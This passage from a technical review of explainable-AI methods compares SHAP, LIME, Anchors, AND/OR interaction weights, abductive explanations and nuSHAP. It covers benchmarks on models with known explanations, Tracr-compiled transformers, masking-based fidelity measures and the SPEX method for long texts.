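Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores correctly answer a different question. SHAP measures how much each value moves the average output as features become known, and x₁ = 1 moves it up and down by equal amounts. An abductive explanation identifies the values that guarantee the output, so its results need not agree with SHAP scores. The critics also define a "misleading" score as one that disagrees with logical relevance, so part of their verdict follows from the definition. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*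 (2023) anticipates an objection to this definition and points out that the definition mirrors one that logic researchers have studied since the 1990s. This shows that the definition isn't ad hoc, but not that feature importance has to mean relevance.

However, a simpler check that requires no formal logic supports the critics. At (1, 1), changing x₂ leaves the output at 1, while changing x₁ raises it to 3/2. Reading x₁'s score of zero as "this feature made no difference here" would therefore be wrong by any ordinary standard. The SHAP scores are accurate averages, but people often read them as statements about the individual case.

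No one outside the group seems to have published a detailed defence of SHAP against this example. Létoffé and colleagues quote one general defence, based on SHAP's contributions to science and business and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They reply, fairly, that popularity cannot establish rigour, but this leaves open how often cases like theirs occur in practice.

They don't blame Shapley's formula. If the payoff of a set is 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, the same formula gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Their tool nuSHAP uses this payoff. But in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), group members Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva call such scores coarse, because every set that fails to guarantee the output gets a payoff of 0, whether it leaves one exception or thousands. They propose payoffs that depend on how many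 exceptions a set excludes, which moves the logical scores some way back towards the graded quantities that SHAP was designed to measure.

### How short a list of AND rules has to be

Since AND weights can reproduce the scores of any function, the claim with real content is that a few large weights are enough. The 2023 proof of this sparsity by Ren and colleagues rests on three conditions:

1. No combination of more than M features has an effect.
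2. On average, the score does not fall as more features become visible.
3. On average, the score does not drop too steeply as features disappear. If m′ of m visible features remain, the average score is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times what it was, for some constant p.

The averages are over all masked inputs with the same number of visible features, and the scores are relative to the fully masked input. If p = 1, for example, hiding half of the visible features can lower the average score by at most half. In the experiments, p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5.

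Ren and colleagues use these conditions to derive a limit on the sum of all the weights for combinations of a given size. The limit grows roughly like a low power of the number of features n, usually much more slowly than the number of combinations. A limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values also limits how many weights can be large. If that sum is 10, at most 20 weights can have an absolute value of 0.5 or more.

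There is a gap between the two steps, because large positive and negative weights can cancel and leave a small sum. Ren and colleagues close this gap by dividing by the share of the total that remains after cancellation. If this share is tiny, the bound allows a great many large weights. The share depends on the weights themselves, so nobody can predict from the three conditions alone how many rules a network will need.

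They tested the theorem on three language models with 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each sentence as features, which makes 1,024 possible rules per sentence. A rule counted as large if its weight was more than 5% of the largest weight.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that met condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of large rules in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
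| Average number in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The actual lists are about six times shorter than the theorem requires. They are also fairly short for the sentences that violate the second condition, even though the proof does not apply to those sentences. So sparsity is more common than the theorem can explain. In these tests, the first condition excluded only the combination of all ten words, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9.

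The proof fails for some functions, such as parity. Suppose a model scores +1 if the number of visible words is odd and −1 if it is even. The weight of a combination of k words is then 2ᵏ for odd k and −2ᵏ for even k. With ten words, 386 weights are above the 5% threshold. Yet one line of code can compute parity by counting the words and checking whether the total is odd, so a long list of AND rules doesn't imply a complicated computation.

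Ren and colleagues name other exceptions, including random noise, periodic functions and large OR relations. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a model to recognise the sky, describing this with AND rules takes 1,023 weights of equal size, while a single OR rule would be enough. The length of the list therefore depends on the kinds of rule allowed as well as on the model.

They conclude that the task is the essential reason for sparsity, not the network's architecture or the sparsity of its parameters. This fits their proof, because all three conditions concern only the model's scores on masked inputs, not how it computes them. A lookup table with the same scores would also meet the conditions and have the same short list. The theorem and the counts are therefore good evidence that the behaviour of these models has a compact description, but they cannot be evidence that the models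 compute with the rules in it.

### Several AND-OR lists for the same scores

Adding OR rules solves the problem of the blue patches but creates another, because the scores no longer determine the weights. Two lists for the invented "not bad" model came up earlier, both with absolute weights that add up to 5. They belong to a whole family. For any number t from 0 to 2, the weights are:

| Rule | Weight | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
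|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | t | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| "bad" | t − 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| "not" OR "bad" | −t | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| "not" AND "bad" | 3 − t | +3 | +2 | +1 |

All of them reproduce the four scores. With only "not" present, the first and third rules apply and give t − t = 0. With only "bad", the second and third apply and give −2. With both words, all four rules apply and add up to +1. With neither word, no rule applies.

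The absolute weights add up to t + (2 − t) + t + (3 − t) = 5 for every t in the range, so the extraction procedure, which minimises this total, has no unique solution. Its result might depend on where the optimisation starts. The tie doesn't depend on the scores being round numbers. If "not" scored 0.1 by itself instead of 0, adding 0.1 to its weight and subtracting 0.1 from the weight of the AND rule would fit the new scores, and the total would still be 5 for every t.

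A reader would draw different conclusions from these lists. At t = 0, "not" does nothing by itself and only reverses "bad". At t = 2, "not" is a strongly positive word, "bad" has no weight of its own, and a penalty applies if either is present. Someone could choose the t = 0 list because it has the fewest rules, but that is another preference for simplicity, which the model's scores don't support.

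The freedom exists because AND rules can replace any OR rule, and it grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 2,036 different AND and OR rules (an AND or an OR of one feature is the same rule), but the model supplies only 1,023 scores relative to the fully masked input. Without a preference for short lists, 1,013 weights are therefore free. Such a preference removes much of this freedom, but not necessarily all of it, as the small example shows. Quoting a single AND or OR rule as a fact about a network is therefore risky, even when the complete list fits perfectly.

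### Two programs with the same explanations

The two programs in the first section, one with stored phrases and one with a switch, showed that a method that uses only a model's scores cannot reveal how the model computes them. Neither of those programs had a step that adds 3. In another pair with the same four scores, one program does:

- Program A starts at 0. If "bad" is present, it subtracts 2. If "not" is present as well, it then adds 3.
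- Program B checks for "bad" first. If the word is missing, it returns 0. Otherwise it looks for "not" and selects +1 if it is there and −2 if it isn't.

Both programs have the same Shapley values, the same AND weights and the same abductive explanation. LIME also gives the same result for both programs if the settings and random samples are the same, and so does Anchors.

The AND weights, −2 and +3, happen to match the steps of program A exactly, but program B never adds 3 to anything. The same explanation is therefore correct for program A and incorrect for program B, and someone who has only the scores cannot tell which case applies.

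More runs cannot distinguish program A from program B, because the two give the same output on every input. More generally, if an explanation depends only on the function f, any two programs that compute f have the same explanation. This holds for any baseline, number of samples or vocabulary of rules.

Abductive explanations might look like an exception, because a solver works through the network's parameters to prove them. But the definition of a sufficient rule mentions only inputs and predicted classes. The solver uses the internals to establish a fact about the outputs, and the same fact holds for any other network with the same outputs. (If a prediction has several abductive explanations, the search may find a different one in each network, but the complete set is the same.)

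Integrated Gradients turns this property into an axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues call it implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. If a bank rewrites its model in different software and every decision stays the same, it would be strange for the stated reasons to change. The axiom therefore suits questions about what a model does, but it also guarantees that the method can't show which of several possible computations the model uses to produce its outputs.

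Layer-wise relevance propagation isn't bound by this limit, since it passes the output score backwards through the actual layers. Take two networks that both compute a + b for inputs of zero or more. The first adds the inputs directly. The second computes 2a + b in one hidden unit and a in another, then subtracts a from 2a + b. If a = b = 1, both networks output 2. One common version of the method passes the score back only through positive contributions, in proportion to their size. In the first network, a and b get 1 each. In the second, the whole score goes to the unit that computes 2a + b, which passes 2/3 of it to a and 1/3 to b, so a gets 4/3 and b gets 2/3.

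These numbers reflect a difference inside the networks. But another version of the method, which also counts negative contributions, gives 1 and 1 for both, so the explanations are again identical. An explanation that uses a network's internals can describe its computation, but whether it does depends on the rule for passing the score back.

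## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

The theorems prove that an explanation can mislead, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need models whose correct explanation they already know. Some plant a rule in the training data and check that a network has learned it. Others choose a model simple enough to read, or build a network whose steps they know in advance. If a model is too complicated for these methods, a solver can still prove whether a particular rule holds.

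A method that gets a two-word rule wrong needs strong evidence before anyone trusts it on a large network. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because test models usually have a few features, one rule and no noise, whereas a large network may have many overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

The correct explanation also depends on the question. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a decision tree with five binary features. For one input, the tree checks all five before it reaches its prediction, but the values of two of them guarantee that prediction whatever the other three are. Marques-Silva calls the other three redundant. That is correct if the question is which features guarantee the prediction, but an account of what the tree did has to include all five checks.

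### Planted AND, OR and XOR rules

An exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is on. XOR is a hard test because neither feature alone gives any information about the result.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) includes *ANDOR*, a group of datasets with planted AND, OR and XOR rules. Each dataset contains every possible combination of inputs, so a network with 100% accuracy must compute the planted function exactly. The benchmark also defines which inputs an explanation should mark. When an AND or an XOR is true, all its inputs matter. When an AND is false, a single input that is off is enough to make it false, and any others are redundant.

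*XAI-Units* (2025) instead uses hand-built models and defines the correct attributions relative to a baseline, since most attribution methods need one. The same scores could therefore pass this benchmark and fail the ANDOR one. Suppose a model computes the XOR of two features, and the input is (1, 0), so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), only the first feature has changed, so it gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets 0. By the ANDOR standard, that misses half of the rule. If the baseline is the average over all four inputs, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼, so both are included in the explanation.

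XOR is also a common test for methods that extract rules from networks. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), every example consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class is the XOR of the first two after rounding. A harder version adds the third number to the XOR. The remaining numbers don't affect the class, so it is easy to see whether the extracted rules use the right features. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that C5.0, a widely used rule learner, took only 0.1 seconds on an XOR benchmark but reached an accuracy of about 52%, barely better than chance. This is probably because C5.0 adds conditions one at a time, and in XOR the first condition doesn't help without the second.

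*NEUROLOGIC* measures fidelity by how often the rules agree with the network, while *xDNN(ASP)* compares the accuracy of the rules with the accuracy of the network. Agreement is the stricter measure, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of the inputs.

Even perfect agreement would leave the network's method open, since planting a rule in the data determines only what a well-trained network outputs.

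### Networks built from known steps

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports the argument that these networks can be used to test explanations, because people can read the program and so check whether an explanation of the compiled network is right.

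*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applies this to four programs: one reverses a list, one sorts it, one sorts it by token frequency, and one calculates what fraction of the previous tokens equal a given one. The method had to identify which attention components each program uses, and it got a perfect score on all four. But no input was longer than six tokens, and each network did only one job. In a language model, the hard part is separating the components for one task from everything else.

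Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct programs from the weights of the transformers they were compiled into. It reproduced just over 30% of the programs exactly, but more than 70% of its outputs computed the right function. So roughly 40% were functionally correct but differed from the original code, though some of the differences may be trivial.

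Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr often produces more layers than the program needs. It describes attempts to make the networks more realistic, such as converting them so that their weights have the same distribution as a trained transformer's. Another benchmark has 86 programs, with networks trained to respond to internal interventions as larger compiled versions do. A third has 121 programs written by GPT-4. These are better tests, but someone still chose a short program first and made a network to fit it. Nobody knows whether a short program exists for most of what a language model does.

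Both tests on compiled networks assess methods that look inside the network. AND interactions have a more direct test case. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed a network in which each hidden unit corresponds to a set of features and outputs zero if the baseline replaces any of them. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units, so each AND weight is a quantity in the network's computation, or the sum of several if more than one unit has the same set. The network reached 99.16% accuracy on handwritten digits, which shows that a network can work this way and perform well. But it works this way by design, so it is little evidence that ordinary networks do, even when their outputs fit a list of AND weights.

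The exact Shapley values follow from the units, so Chen and colleagues could also check fast approximations of SHAP. The table shows the typical error in a feature's score (the root mean squared error).

| Dataset | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP | Calculated from the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.701 | 0.270 | 0.00000002 |
| Yeast | 1.311 | 0.467 | 0.00000003 |
| TV news | 0.758 | 0.526 | 0.00000006 |

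Methods that sample masked inputs came closer, but usually needed thousands of runs to be fairly accurate. The errors may be smaller on ordinary networks, since this architecture is unusual and DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the layers. Still, users have reason to check whether a SHAP score is the exact Shapley value or a rough estimate.

### LIME and Anchors on readable text classifiers

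In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested LIME and Anchors on sentiment classifiers simple enough to understand directly. Some were explicit rules about which words a review contains. Others were logistic models, which give each word a weight and predict "positive" if the total is high enough. The reviews came from three public datasets, and they explained only positive predictions.

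LIME and Anchors both passed the easiest test, in which a classifier predicts "positive" whenever it sees "good". LIME gives "good" a high weight and the other words almost none, and the anchor is "good".

The next classifier predicts "positive" if the review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. Anchors returned only "good", as it did for the simpler classifier. This anchor is correct, since "good" guarantees the prediction and no shorter rule would. But it leaves out the model's second way of reaching the same prediction. LIME's list includes all three words, though it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" count only as a pair.

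Anchors gave stranger results when words were repeated. One classifier requires both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. When a fifth "very" is added, the anchor tends to omit that word.

The sampling explains this. Anchors masks each occurrence of a word separately, with a probability of ½. If the rule fixes only "good", the prediction fails when every "very" happens to be masked:

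- With four occurrences, this has a probability of (½)⁴, so the precision of "good" alone is 93.75%.
- With five, it has a probability of (½)⁵, and the precision is 96.9%.

The default threshold is 95%, so the fifth "very" is enough to make "good" a valid anchor by itself. LIME avoids the problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

A third classifier accepts reviews that contain both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". When the review had four occurrences of "very", some runs returned the anchor "good" AND "not", which combines one word from each pair. This anchor fails only when the masking removes "bad" and all four occurrences of "very", which happens in one of 32 copies on average. Its precision is therefore 96.9%, which makes it a valid anchor even though it does not match the classifier's logic.

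Lopardo and Garreau call the effect of repetition surprising and undesirable. Anchors found rules that meet its own definition, using a way of masking text that makes repeated words hard to remove, so the effect is not a programming error.

For logistic models, the study also measured how well each method finds the most important words. A word's true importance is its weight times the number that represents it in the input. If the anchor had three words, for example, the study compared both the anchor and LIME's top three words with the three words of highest true importance. A score of 1 means that the method's set of words is identical to the true set.

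| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

On the IMDB reviews, LIME took less than a second on average and Anchors took 34 seconds. LIME is clearly the better tool for this task, but the task suits it because a logistic model adds up weights, which is the kind of behaviour LIME assumes. Earlier theorems had already shown that LIME recovers the coefficients of linear models. Anchors looks for words that are enough for the prediction. If "great" and "excellent" are each enough, either is a valid anchor, but the test gives credit only for the one with the larger weight. Long reviews probably contain many such words, which might be why Anchors did worst on IMDB.

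### Checking rules with a solver

Researchers can also check rule explanations of models that are too complicated to read. They use a solver to determine whether any input satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction from the model. If such an input exists, the rule is not sufficient for the prediction.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran the first large audit of this kind, on models made of 50 decision trees per class. LIME doesn't produce rules, so they treated its highest-scoring features as a rule. They also chose how many features LIME returned, based on a rule that the solver had already proved, which gave LIME some help.

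| Dataset | Invalid anchors | Invalid LIME explanations | Average length of anchors | Average length of the shortest valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Rule length accounts for much of this result. On the German credit data, a valid rule needs at least 6.3 features on average, but the rules Anchors produced averaged 2.2. On the lending data, one or two features are usually enough, and Anchors was almost always right.

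The same paper gives a small example of how an anchor can fail. A model sorts animals into seven classes with seven tiny trees, one per class, each of which tests a single feature. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. According to the anchor for this prediction, an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But the dataset also contains a toad that meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the seven trees tests for hair or teeth, so two of the anchor's four conditions involve features that the model doesn't use.

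After the solver's repair, the rule is that the model classifies any animal with a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs as a reptile. This rule has no exceptions, but it leaves out venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests. The viper's venom gave "reptile" its winning score of 0.029. The rule can omit venom because, when the six conditions hold, every other class scores so low that "reptile" would win even without it.

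### Does the audit ask too much of Anchors?

Anchors guarantees only 95% precision among altered copies of one input, whereas a rule fails the audit if it has a single exception anywhere in the input space. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not surprising" that most of the explanations fail, because they are local. Marques-Silva replies that the Anchors paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But the same description says the rule holds "locally", and the formal definition allows exceptions. The audit therefore refutes a strong reading of anchors that many users may have, but not the method's actual guarantee.

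Knowing how many exceptions a rule has would be more informative than knowing whether it has any. Marques-Silva cites a separate study that estimated this, and reports that the chance of a wrong prediction was significant.

The other objection is that many exceptions, such as an unmarried husband, cannot occur. To exclude such inputs, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learned rules such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the status is 'married'" from the training data, and kept only those that held for every training example. On new data, the rules were right more than 99% of the time on average. The researchers then audited LIME, SHAP and Anchors on 62 versions of 24 datasets. The table shows the average share of valid explanations with and without the impossible inputs.

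| Model | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 6% → 31% | 49% → 92% | 24% → 74% |
| Boosted trees | 38% → 61% | 73% → 94% | 14% → 73% |
| Binarized neural networks | 8% → 48% | 59% → 95% | 7% → 70% |

Most of the anchors that failed therefore did so only on inputs that probably never occur. The 2019 figures correctly include these failures, but they are a poor guide to how often an anchor would mislead someone about a real applicant. More than a quarter of anchors still had an exception, which a 95% threshold permits.

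Yu and colleagues turned scores into a rule by keeping every feature whose score pointed towards the predicted class. This can produce a long list, and longer lists are more likely to be sufficient (a list of all the features always is). For all three methods, the valid explanations were usually much longer than necessary, so the results do not show that SHAP finds the best rules.

The proved rules also changed. For decision lists on the income data, the shortest ones fell from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7. But the proof now depends on the learned rules, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a real applicant who breaks one of them.

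In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) compared rankings instead of rules, using a model that detects network attacks from 18 features. They ranked the features in a proved rule first and all the others second, then compared this ranking with those from SHAP and LIME. The average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. They describe the formal explanations as 100% correct and present the low agreement as a failure of SHAP and LIME.

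However, a ranking with only two levels cannot match a full ranking perfectly. If the proved rule has three features and SHAP ranks exactly those three at the top, the correlation is still only 0.65. There may also be other proved rules for the same prediction, with different features. These problems make 0.14 look worse than it is, though they probably don't fully explain such low results. They don't affect another test in the same study, in which the researchers ran each method twice on the same inputs. SHAP gave identical rankings, while LIME's rankings changed every time.

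### Pixels with no connection to the network

Sometimes a network's connections are enough to prove that a feature is irrelevant. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using units that either fire or stay silent at each time step. In the simplest networks, every connection has a weight of 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 is the same as no connection. Some of the 784 pixels had no connection to any unit in the hidden layer, the layer between the input and the output, so they could not affect the prediction.

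Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if the size of its score exceeded a threshold. Many of these pixels had no connection:

| Sample size used by SHAP | Pixels scored as relevant that had no connection | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 seconds |

The average is 47%. This is a serious failure, because the correct answer is indisputable under any definition of importance. An abductive explanation can never contain such a pixel, because the rule would be just as sufficient without it.

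Kar and colleagues blame SHAP's errors on its treatment of the network as a black box, which seems only partly right. When calculated exactly, the marginal version of SHAP gives a disconnected pixel a score of zero without access to the network's wiring. The share of errors also falls as the sample grows, which suggests sampling error. The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a higher one might remove many small false scores. The test is therefore evidence against SHAP's estimates for images with hundreds of features, but not against Shapley values themselves.

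Avoiding the error took the faster of two solvers between three and eight minutes per explanation on the networks with weights of 0 or 1, and the average rule contained between 98 and 214 pixels. These networks only had to tell apart the digits 1, 5 and 9.

### Shapley values computed from sufficiency

nuSHAP, the tool by Létoffé and colleagues, tries to combine the two families. It uses Shapley's formula with the payoff mentioned in the previous section: v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the probability that, when someone fixes the features in random order, this one completes a sufficient set. For the invented review "not bad", the original model needs both words, so each gets ½. In the additive model, "not" is sufficient, so it gets 1 and "bad" gets 0. nuSHAP therefore distinguishes two models to which SHAP gives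 the same scores.

A simple function from Marques-Silva's 2023 paper shows how much the two rankings can differ. It has four on-off features and outputs 1 if the fourth is on and exactly two of the other three are on. When all four are on, the output is 0. Switching off the fourth leaves the output at 0, while switching off any one of the others changes it to 1. For this input, SHAP gives 0.17 to the fourth feature and −0.12 to each of the others, so the fourth has the largest score in absolute terms. The payoff above gives 0 to the fourth and ⅓ to each of the others.

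For complicated models, nuSHAP cannot prove that a set of features is sufficient over the whole input space, so it checks only whether the set fixes the prediction within a sample. To compare the tools fairly, Létoffé and colleagues recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. They explained 50 predictions for each tabular dataset and 20 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured how much the two rankings of the top five features overlap. Where the table shows a range, the result depends on whether SHAP's features are ranked by score or by absolute score.

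| Dataset | Model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69–0.70 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.50–0.53 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.41–0.42 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31–0.37 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.17–0.43 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19–0.21 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.19–0.20 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.12–0.17 |
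| coil | boosted trees | 0.05–0.08 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. This conclusion is too strong for iris and mux6, but fair for the datasets at the bottom of the table.

Low overlap does not show which ranking is right, because SHAP scores average effects and nuSHAP scores sufficiency.

The overlap measure also exaggerates some differences. With Létoffé and colleagues' settings, the top place has about half of the total weight, so two lists that are identical except that their first two features are swapped get an overlap of only 0.47 out of a possible 0.97. The number of features also affects the overlap. Iris has only four, so the lists must eventually contain the same ones. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if both tools selected the same pen stroke but different pixels in it, their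 overlap would be zero.

nuSHAP's ranking for MNIST may also depend heavily on the sample. When few of the sampled images share a pixel's exact value, fixing one or two pixels can be enough to rule out every sampled image with a different prediction. The pixels then count as sufficient, although the network might change its answer for an image that nobody sampled.

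## Masking tests on trained models

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large language model in advance, but researchers can still treat an explanation as a set of predictions. If an explanation gives the word "not" a high score, for example, masking "not" should change the output. Masking tests compare such predictions with the model's actual outputs.

### Three measures that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues compare three established measures. Infidelity checks the numbers in an attribution. The tester masks a set of features S, adds up their attributions, and compares the total with the actual drop in the model's score:

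infidelity = average over S of [ Σ φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without S)) ]²

where the sum runs over the features in S. A low value is good. For the invented review "not bad", SHAP's attributions are +1.5 and −0.5, but masking the two words one at a time lowers the score by 3 and 1. Both predictions are off by 1.5, so the infidelity is 2.25. Attributions of +3 and +1, which are roughly what LIME gives with its default settings, get a perfect 0.

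The result changes if the test also masks both words together. For that mask, LIME's attributions predict a drop of 4 and SHAP's predict a drop of 1, which is the actual drop. With all three masks, the infidelity is 3 for LIME and 1.5 for SHAP. Changing the masks can therefore reverse the ranking even with a single measure.

The other two measures check a set R of features that the explanation picks out as important, such as the two with the highest attributions:

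sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R left)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency should be low, because the important features should be enough to keep the score up. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall without them. (Unlike the proof behind an abductive explanation, this kind of sufficiency checks only one masked input.)

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features to show that the measures can disagree. The score is 20 when all four are present. Masking feature 1 alone lowers it by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. When only two features are left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations of the same output, with infidelity calculated by masking one feature at a time.

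| Explanation | Attributions of features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Sufficiency ranks B above C because B's two features alone reach a score of 7, while C's reach only 6. Comprehensiveness ranks C above B because masking C's features leaves a score of 1, while masking B's leaves 5. Infidelity ranks A above both, although A's top two features add almost nothing to the score without the others.

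A list of important features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, so none of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation. For instance, a developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark would want to know what the model predicts without it, which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures.

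They also rewrote eight published measures in a common form. All eight use only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so even the right one for a given use measures output fidelity, not faithfulness to the computation.

### Equal scores, different reasons

Explanations that disagree with each other can also do equally well on the same test. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time, under constraints such as vehicle capacity and when customers accept deliveries. Afifi explained the networks' choices with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

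The test altered the data of the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the network then made a different choice. When the gradient was used to find that customer, the choice changed in about half of the steps. The average rates for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were within two percentage points of each other, but the methods attributed the choices to different features. For the networks with a standard attention-based encoder, the gradient put about 60% of the attribution on capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients put more than 40% on time windows. DeepLIFT put the largest share on a remaining category that includes the current state of the route. A dispatcher who asked why the van was going to a particular customer next could therefore get three different answers from methods with nearly the same test score.

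The test changes customers, but the methods' answers are about kinds of constraint, so two methods can agree on which customer matters and disagree on whether the reason is order size or delivery time. To check the reason, the test would have to change time windows and capacities separately.

Afifi also ran the test on untrained copies of the networks with random weights. For the attention-based networks, altering the top customer changed the choice in 27% of steps in the random copies, compared with 47% in the trained networks. For two graph-based designs, it changed the random copies' choice in only 12% and 14% of steps. A good score on a deletion test can therefore come partly from the architecture, and testing a random copy helps to measure how much.

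### How SPEX finds combinations among 1,000 words

Extracting AND weights is practical only for a handful of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found a way to search for important combinations in texts of more than 1,000 words. They assume that only a few combinations matter, and they replace the AND weights with Fourier weights:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

The sum runs over all sets S of features left in place. The Fourier weight of a combination T is an average of the model's scores, in which each score keeps its sign if an even number of T's features are present and has its sign flipped if the number is odd. For "not bad", the weights are −0.75 for "not", +0.25 for "bad", +0.75 for the pair, and −0.25 for the empty set. These weights contain the same information as the AND weights. For example, multiplying the pair's +0.75 by 4 gives its AND weight of +3.

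Fourier weights are less sensitive to noise than AND weights because they are averages. For a ten-word combination, independent noise in the scores grows 32-fold in the AND weight but shrinks to 1/32 in the Fourier weight.

SPEX finds the large weights without computing the others:

1. It runs the model on 256 masked inputs that follow a regular pattern. Because of the pattern, a short calculation turns the scores into 256 totals, each of which is the sum of a known group of Fourier weights. If few weights are large, most groups contain at most one of them.
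2. To find out which combination a large weight belongs to, it flips certain features in all 256 masks, so that present ones become absent and vice versa. The weight changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the flipped features. After enough flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the combination.
3. It subtracts the weights it has found from the other totals, which can reveal weights that were hidden before, and repeats the search. It uses three different groupings, so that two large weights in the same group will probably be apart in another.

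Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 words. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message despite interference, to choose its flips. With the settings in the study, 55 flips are enough for combinations of up to about five words. Including the unflipped masks, SPEX runs the model 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 times, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times for the exhaustive method.

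### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks:

- Sentiment: a DistilBERT model classified 160 film reviews, and the features were words.
- HotpotQA: a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 100 questions whose answers depend on several Wikipedia articles. The features were sentences.
- DROP: the same Llama model answered 100 questions that require counting, sorting or adding up facts in a paragraph. The features were words.

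For the two question-answering tasks, the score measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. A symbol for an unknown word replaced each masked part of the input. Each method had to predict the model's scores on 10,000 random masked versions of each input.

The table shows the average R², which is negative if a method does worse than always predicting the average. The last column gives the best result from several indices that assign weights to all combinations of up to two, three or four features. These indices took too long to compute for longer inputs.

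| Task | Number of features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best low-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
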